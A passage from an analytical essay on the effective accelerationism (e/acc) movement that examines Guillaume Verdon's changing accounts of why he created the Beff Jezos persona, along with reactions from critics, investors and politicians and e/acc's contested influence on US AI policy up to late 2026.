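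He also explained "effective" in a new way. He said he had always tried to live in whatever way would most affect the course of civilization, and that e/acc was his attempt to give other people the same attitude. He mentioned coaching a few young entrepreneurs this way and wondering how to do it for everyone.

### An "instrumental character", July 2026

By 2026 Verdon was willing to argue with his opponents in person. The physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him at Manifest, a Berkeley conference where many attendees fear AI, for the podcast Manifold and a documentary called Machine God. The episode, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, came out in July. Its transcript labels the speakers. It gets names wrong (bayeslord appears as both "Basedlord" and "Baize"), but the meaning is nearly always clear.

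When Hsu asked what he says to people who fear that AI will kill everyone, Verdon replied that he asks "if they have an anxiety disorder, first of all". He took that back with "No, no", then argued for several minutes that dwelling on disaster makes it more likely. The answer is typical of how he mixes joking with serious argument.

When an interviewer called John later asked about the history of the pseudonym, Verdon now said he had chosen "Beff Jezos" as cover, so that people would associate him with Amazon rather than Google, where he worked. This may be true, though a pun on Jeff Bezos's name would be an odd way to pass for an Amazon employee, and it doesn't rule out that Verdon also found the name funny.

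He was modest about the writing. He said the friends "kinda just decided to write down some notes" after a long Space, and the notes became the first post. He wrote the manifesto with bayeslord during a two-week holiday, which he expected to be his last for ten years because his company was about to start. His thought was "let me try my hand at philosophy."

He was more calculating about the character. He said Twitter's algorithm at the time rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, so opinion on any subject drifted to two extremes. Fear of AI was already one extreme, so he needed to take up the opposite one to create a second camp, whatever he himself thought about safety. He therefore invented an "instrumental character" with a different manner from his own, and posted up to a hundred short tweets a day because nobody reads long, careful ones.

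"Not that it's kayfabe or LARP," he added, according to Hsu. Kayfabe is professional wrestlers' pretence that their staged fights are real, and LARP, short for live-action role-play, is online slang for pretending to be something you aren't. He was claiming that he had exaggerated his manner for effect but was sincere about the cause.

### Hindsight or different questions

Verdon may have come to see a plan in something that was partly an accident, as people often do after a success. Or he may have been answering different questions.

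Much of the difference between the founders' statements comes from the questions they were answering. "Troll" and "joke label" were explanations of the name, and "shitpost" described the announcement. The cover story and the instrumental character were replies to a question about the pseudonym. Verdon brought up the physics and the childhood mission when explaining where he got his ideas. These statements are compatible, and Verdon didn't add the serious ones later to look respectable. In March 2023, while still anonymous, he mentioned his lifelong interest before he mentioned trolling.

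They don't explain everything, however. The host of the February 2024 Space asked how e/acc started, the same question somebody had asked in March 2023, but this time Verdon's long answer left out the trolling. By then his name was public, and he had a company and investors. He probably left out the joke because it had become less useful to him.

His claims about designing e/acc show more signs of hindsight. In 2023 he said he had worked on the "nugget" "to some extent", but a year later he described it as part of a three-phase plan. In 2026 he told Hsu that e/acc was needed because fear of AI was "the only ideology" when he came to the Bay Area "three and some change years ago". That puts his arrival in late 2022 or early 2023, when e/acc already had its name, which is too late to explain why he started it. He had lived in the area before, when he worked at Google, so he may have been thinking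 of his return and of why he kept going.

Even the earliest testimony dates from after e/acc had spread, so "designed" may already have been hindsight in March 2023. The announcement's invitation to join shows that Jezos wanted followers in May 2022, but not that he was engineering a virus.

Verdon's 2026 description of the Jezos character raises a different doubt, because it implies that the tweets were more extreme than his own opinions. But in the same interview he said that in the past he "was all about just pure decentralization", and that he now accepts that some central control is necessary. If so, he meant at least some of the extremism at the time. Nobody can now tell which of his old tweets he believed and which he made more extreme for the algorithm. The July notes are a safer guide to what he thought in 2022, since by his own account he exaggerated to suit short tweets and kept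 his more careful arguments for longer formats.

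## How seriously others took e/acc, 2022 to 2026

### Bafflement

The first people to read Jezos's announcement knew nothing of the 3 a.m. conversations or his plans for the culture, and saw only a grand tweet from a man with a silly name. According to The New Atlantis, some liked it, some didn't, and several posted "What the f*** is e/acc". Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword, which he supposed was "unavoidable for Twitter subcultures". He was treating e/acc as a fashion rather than a joke.

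Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the tech industry, seems to have taken the founders seriously. She called them "absolutely bonkers" and added, "Their fanaticism + god complex is exhausting." People don't usually accuse someone of fanaticism if they think that person is joking. Her reaction is good evidence of how e/acc came across, though it can't show what the founders meant.

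### Andreessen, Tan and the profile label

In the March 2023 Space, Marc Andreessen called himself "an un-ironic accelerationist". According to the notes on diyhpl.us, he was contrasting himself with most accelerationists of the left and right, who he said want to speed things up in order to break them. He wanted speed because he thought growth had stagnated since the 1970s, and that without growth, politics turns into a fight over who gets what. Out of context, the phrase could be misread as a hint that the other accelerationists were being ironic.

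"I'm not sure if I'm a full effective accelerationist, you tell me," he said. After describing his views, he asked, "Is that e/acc?" and Jezos answered, "Nailed it."

Those terms made it easy to join. Andreessen had said nothing about entropy or about intelligence leaving biology behind, and an economist worried about slow growth could have agreed with most of what he said. The founders had a strange philosophy, but they were happy to include people who only wanted more technology. A well-known person's adoption of the label was therefore a sign of some sympathy with e/acc, but not necessarily with the July notes.

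Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up funder Y Combinator, both put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles. Asparouhova also lists Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of Intercom, and the science investor Jim O'Neill among those who took an interest. Some of them also added the label to show solidarity.

Adding "e/acc" to a profile is easy, and people can do it out of conviction, friendliness or mischief. Tan, at least, also defended e/acc, with no sign of joking. When the YouTuber Joe Scott made a video connecting it with the older accelerationism, Tan replied in a tweet, reproduced by Xenogothic, that this was "disconnected from reality". He said he was a moderate Democrat, that e/acc was nonpartisan, and that its supporters cared about "creating as much human abundance as possible".

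### Alarm

The musician Grimes, who moves in tech circles, told the founders in another Space that March to be careful how they expressed themselves. "You are freaking people out," she said. She thought they were causing panic at non-profits, which were then pushing for government regulation, and she warned them that powerful people were watching. If she was right, their extreme tone was adding to the fear of AI that Verdon later said it was meant to counter.

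By October 2023, when Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, most of the joking had gone. About the only funny things in the document are the Twitter handles of Jezos and bayeslord, which he listed at the end with Nick Land and Adam Smith among the "patron saints" whose work readers should study. He wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

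A month later, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within a week. Journalists presented the affair as a battle between effective altruists and accelerationists. This coverage did a lot to make e/acc known outside Silicon Valley, though the movement had no obvious part in the affair. Altman was also a poor fit for the accelerationist role, since he had asked for regulation.

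Politicians noticed e/acc. At a defence forum in December 2023, the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned against the "move fast and break things" attitude of what she called "effective acceleration". "You can't break things when you are talking about AI," she said. In a committee hearing recorded on openparliament.ca, the Canadian MP Michelle Rempel asked for a yes or no on effective accelerationism. She described it as a "mantra" of Andreessen and the AI scientist Yann LeCun that industry should regulate itself.

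Both politicians treated e/acc as a position that somebody might act on. Rempel's version also shows how the label had drifted, since it left out the friends who coined the term, along with their physics, and put two famous men in their place.

### Whether to ignore it

The name e/acc made fun of effective altruists, so they had the most reason to wonder whether to respond. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread where one reader had thought e/acc was ironic, another person replied that its members were earnest. They "think they're the good guys", this person wrote, and believe that AI safety advocates are blocking the way to long life, prosperity and the colonisation of the galaxy.

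Another participant, who had listened to Jezos and his friends on Twitter Spaces, said they "unironically argue" that the universe's purpose is to increase entropy and that people should therefore help it along. When somebody pointed out that what the universe does may differ from what is good, they answered that fighting the universe was hopeless. The listener despised their philosophy and called it weak and cowardly. A hostile witness could have dismissed them more easily by saying they were joking, so the word "unironically" is some evidence that they were serious.

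Someone else in the thread thought that effective altruists should stop wasting time on e/acc because its arguments were "unusually bad" and its supporters were "not a politically or socially powerful or persuasive group". This participant thought other AI accelerationists did deserve an answer. A reader who had been inclined to agree replied that the situation was changing, because the chief executive of Notion and the president of Y Combinator now identified as e/acc. (The reader may have meant Prucha, a co-founder of Notion, rather than its chief executive.) Ignoring e/acc might slow its growth, but it might also lose people whom a good counter-argument would have kept.

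The reply made the stronger argument, because ignoring a group makes sense while nobody important is listening to it, and by then important people were. Neither side needed to know whether e/acc was ironic, since a joke can also win over an investor. Elsewhere on the forum, an effective altruist who understood the joke wrote a response anyway, complaining that the name "was chosen to mock people like me" but finding the disagreement "far too important for me to just ignore".

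### What critics made of the style

The writers who examined e/acc at length didn't conclude that it was a hoax, but they disagreed about what lay behind the jokes and whether the jokes mattered.

Asparouhova made the best case that e/acc was a sincere movement that used jokes. She admits that its supporters can be juvenile and that their memes can obscure their ideas. But she thinks they were responding to a real change in how engineers felt about their work. After the 2016 election, the public turned against the tech industry, and many engineers became ashamed of work they had once thought heroic. E/acc let them be proud of it again, including the many who had nothing to do with AI. She calls e/acc a "cultural mirror" without a programme, which is close to Jezos's description of it as a "meta philosophy".

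This also suggests a reason for the jokes, though not one she gives. People who have learned to be embarrassed by their ambitions may find it easier to admit to them jokingly. Her view fits the founders' testimony well, but it is less informative about their followers, because each of them can see something different in e/acc. In an informal Twitter poll she cites, e/acc's supporters split about evenly between left and right. A large following of that kind shows that the mood was real, but it doesn't show that many people believed any particular idea.

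Molly White was harsher, arguing in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that both e/acc and effective altruism put a thin layer of philosophy over the tech industry's usual greed, and that either can justify almost anything its supporters already want to do. She asked where to find the billionaires who had adopted an "effective -ism" and then discovered that their own fortunes were indefensible. She suspected that e/acc's thermodynamics was there to impress technologists who trust anything that sounds scientific.

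White's question about the billionaires is a good one, and it applies to Andreessen, whose firm would profit from lighter rules, though people can sincerely believe what makes them rich. White points out that he had published similar manifestos in 2011 and 2020, which supports her claim that e/acc repackaged old ideas but also suggests that he really holds these opinions. Verdon is a harder case for her because he gave up a job at a large company and went into debt before e/acc had any famous supporters, although he was founding an AI business and stood to gain.

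E/acc's supporters also boasted about the profit motive, which makes it hard to see the ideology as a veneer for that motive. *Merchants of Death* (Breland, 2024) describes e/acc as an ideology in which profit-driven innovation is morally good.

Mattie Colquhoun, who writes Xenogothic, found e/acc unintentionally funny. Colquhoun and other veterans of the older accelerationist movement had thought from the start that it was "a centrist accelerationism", which they meant as an insult. Tan then announced that he was a centrist, apparently expecting the label to count in his favor.

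There is a serious argument behind the mockery. The cultural theorist Mark Fisher wanted to accelerate only those processes "that capitalism cannot but obstruct", meaning the desires it awakens and then can't satisfy. E/acc's supporters, the argument goes, don't distinguish progress from capitalism, so they have kept the acceleration but dropped the reason for it. That seems right about Tan and Andreessen. It is less convincing about the founders, since the July notes' indifference to whether intelligence stays human is hardly centrist, and Nick Land, the least moderate accelerationist, has expressed support for e/acc. A diluted theory may still be sincere, and Colquhoun's joke about Tan only works if Tan meant what he wrote.

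Émile Torres showed little interest in e/acc's tone. The Truthdig essay *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* mentions the "spooneristic pseudonym" and moves straight on to the doctrine. Torres calls e/acc's quarrel with longtermism, the branch of effective altruism concerned with the far future, a "family dispute". Both camps want civilization to spread through space and climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy, and both can accept non-biological successors. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days while Altman was out, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI.

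Torres thinks both camps are "equally dangerous in their own ways". This is the best answer to anyone who dismisses e/acc as a joke, because a company that drops its safeguards as a joke is still operating without them.

The resemblance between the two camps is less useful for deciding what to do about AI now. Verdon has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". Someone who agrees with him about the galaxies but puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten will want the opposite policy. Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of ideologies that, in Torres's view, includes both camps. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that we learn anything from the label.

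By May 2025 the criticism had become more openly political. Mike Brock, a former tech executive, attacked the movement in an essay that Techdirt republished, *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*. He argued that if technology follows a fixed course, voters have nothing left to decide and anyone who objects is just an obstacle. Calling objectors "decels" dismisses them without answering them. The smile in the title is e/acc's optimism, which he thinks makes it attractive for voters to give up their say over technology.

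Brock is right about the fatalism, which is plain in zestular's claim that nobody can stop technocapital. But fatalism isn't enough to support his charge of authoritarianism, and at points of fascism. Most of his evidence comes from Andreessen's manifesto, in which markets, rather than governments, decide which technologies people get. That leaves democracy a small role, but it isn't a call for a dictator, and Jezos and bayeslord argued against central control at length. The smile doesn't conceal much either, since Andreessen says openly that he doesn't want governments to decide.

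### The label and the laws

When Donald Trump won the 2024 election, some tech executives talked as though e/acc had won too. Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, named effective accelerationism in his comments on the result. Aaron Levie, chief executive of Box, looked forward to less "red tape and over-regulation".

Remarks like these show how far the label had spread. It is much harder to show that e/acc changed a policy, since that would mean finding an official who acted differently because of its ideas or members.

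Andreessen is the most promising link. In July 2024 he and his partner Ben Horowitz explained on a podcast why they were backing Trump. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes them describing a three-hour dinner at Trump's golf club and praising his platform's promise to repeal President Biden's "dangerous executive order" on AI. Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, says Trump rewrote part of the platform after the dinner, but the quotations don't establish that. Andreessen says they "discussed all these topics and confirmed all this", which could mean that Trump had already made up his mind.

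Horowitz also recalled Trump's reasoning that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win," because otherwise China would. This is nearly the reverse of e/acc, which starts from the premise that AI isn't scary. Andreessen had been campaigning against obstacles to technology long before May 2022, so he would probably have said much the same at dinner even if nobody had coined the term e/acc.

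The investors didn't get everything they wanted from the arrangement, either. By June 2026, Masnick was mocking them because, in the words of his headline, "Trump Is Shutting Down AI".

The clearest case of accelerationists changing a policy came that spring. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model worried the White House enough that officials considered reviewing advanced models before release. Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after David Sacks and industry leaders objected. Sacks, an investor who co-hosts the podcast All-In, had been Trump's AI adviser. He and the others warned that three months was a very long time in AI and that the delay could slow American labs while China raced ahead.

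Basu calls Trump's approach an "accelerationist AI doctrine" but traces it to Sacks, Andreessen and the circle around the podcast, without mentioning e/acc or its founders. The argument that persuaded the administration was about China. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) gives the same explanation, that the administration treats America's lead as a matter of national security and can therefore call any slowdown dangerous. The July notes contain no such argument. Their writers distrusted large states and hoped for an archipelago of small ones, so they had no obvious reason to care which superpower came first.

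On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI), a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Rempel had described e/acc in almost the same way.

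The match is inexact, because one of e/acc's main complaints was that a few big companies might end up controlling AI, so its supporters had little reason to celebrate an agreement between a president and six of the industry's biggest companies.

### Dead, or at the forefront

Early in 2026, the LessWrong essay on the slow death of the accelerationist declared the movement "for the most part, dead". It placed the peak in the summer of 2024 and said that hardly anybody now mentioned e/acc on Twitter or on popular technology podcasts. It argued that believing in AI stopped setting people apart once everybody agreed that AI mattered. The essay gives no figures to support this, and Verdon, at least, was still publicly active. He appeared at Manifest and debated Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who promotes a more cautious rival called d/acc.

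A reader of the essay suggested that e/acc had faded because it had won. In this reader's view, its supporters had wanted an unregulated tech industry and largely got one, and like the Dadaists and Futurists they had nothing left to shock people with. This assumes that e/acc brought about that outcome, and movements also fade for more ordinary reasons. Benjamin Noys, the critic who named accelerationism, wrote in e-flux (2025) that the older version had failed to last because its supporters never thought hard enough about technology and merely replaced fear of it with love.

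By contrast, in October 2026 a column in *P(doom)*, a student newspaper at Imperial College London, said that events in August and September had pushed e/acc to the forefront of the debate about AI safety (Mathur, 2026). The column opens with a picture of Trump with a raised fist, captioned "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country." An X account linked to the Department of War had posted the picture on 16 September.

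Mathur and the LessWrong essayist were probably considering different groups. The essayist looked for people who still used the name and found few. Mathur counted powerful people who want what e/acc wanted, such as Trump and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, but gives no sign that either has called himself e/acc. The Department of War picture is closer to the original pun, since both make fun of effective altruists. But effective altruists had many other enemies by 2026, and whoever made the picture may not have heard of Beff Jezos.

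Mathur also makes an unusual mistake about e/acc's origin, writing that Andreessen and Verdon "launched the e/acc movement" together as a rejection of effective altruism. The column leaves out Zestular, the friends on Twitter and the midnight pun, so it gives no hint that anyone might have been joking.
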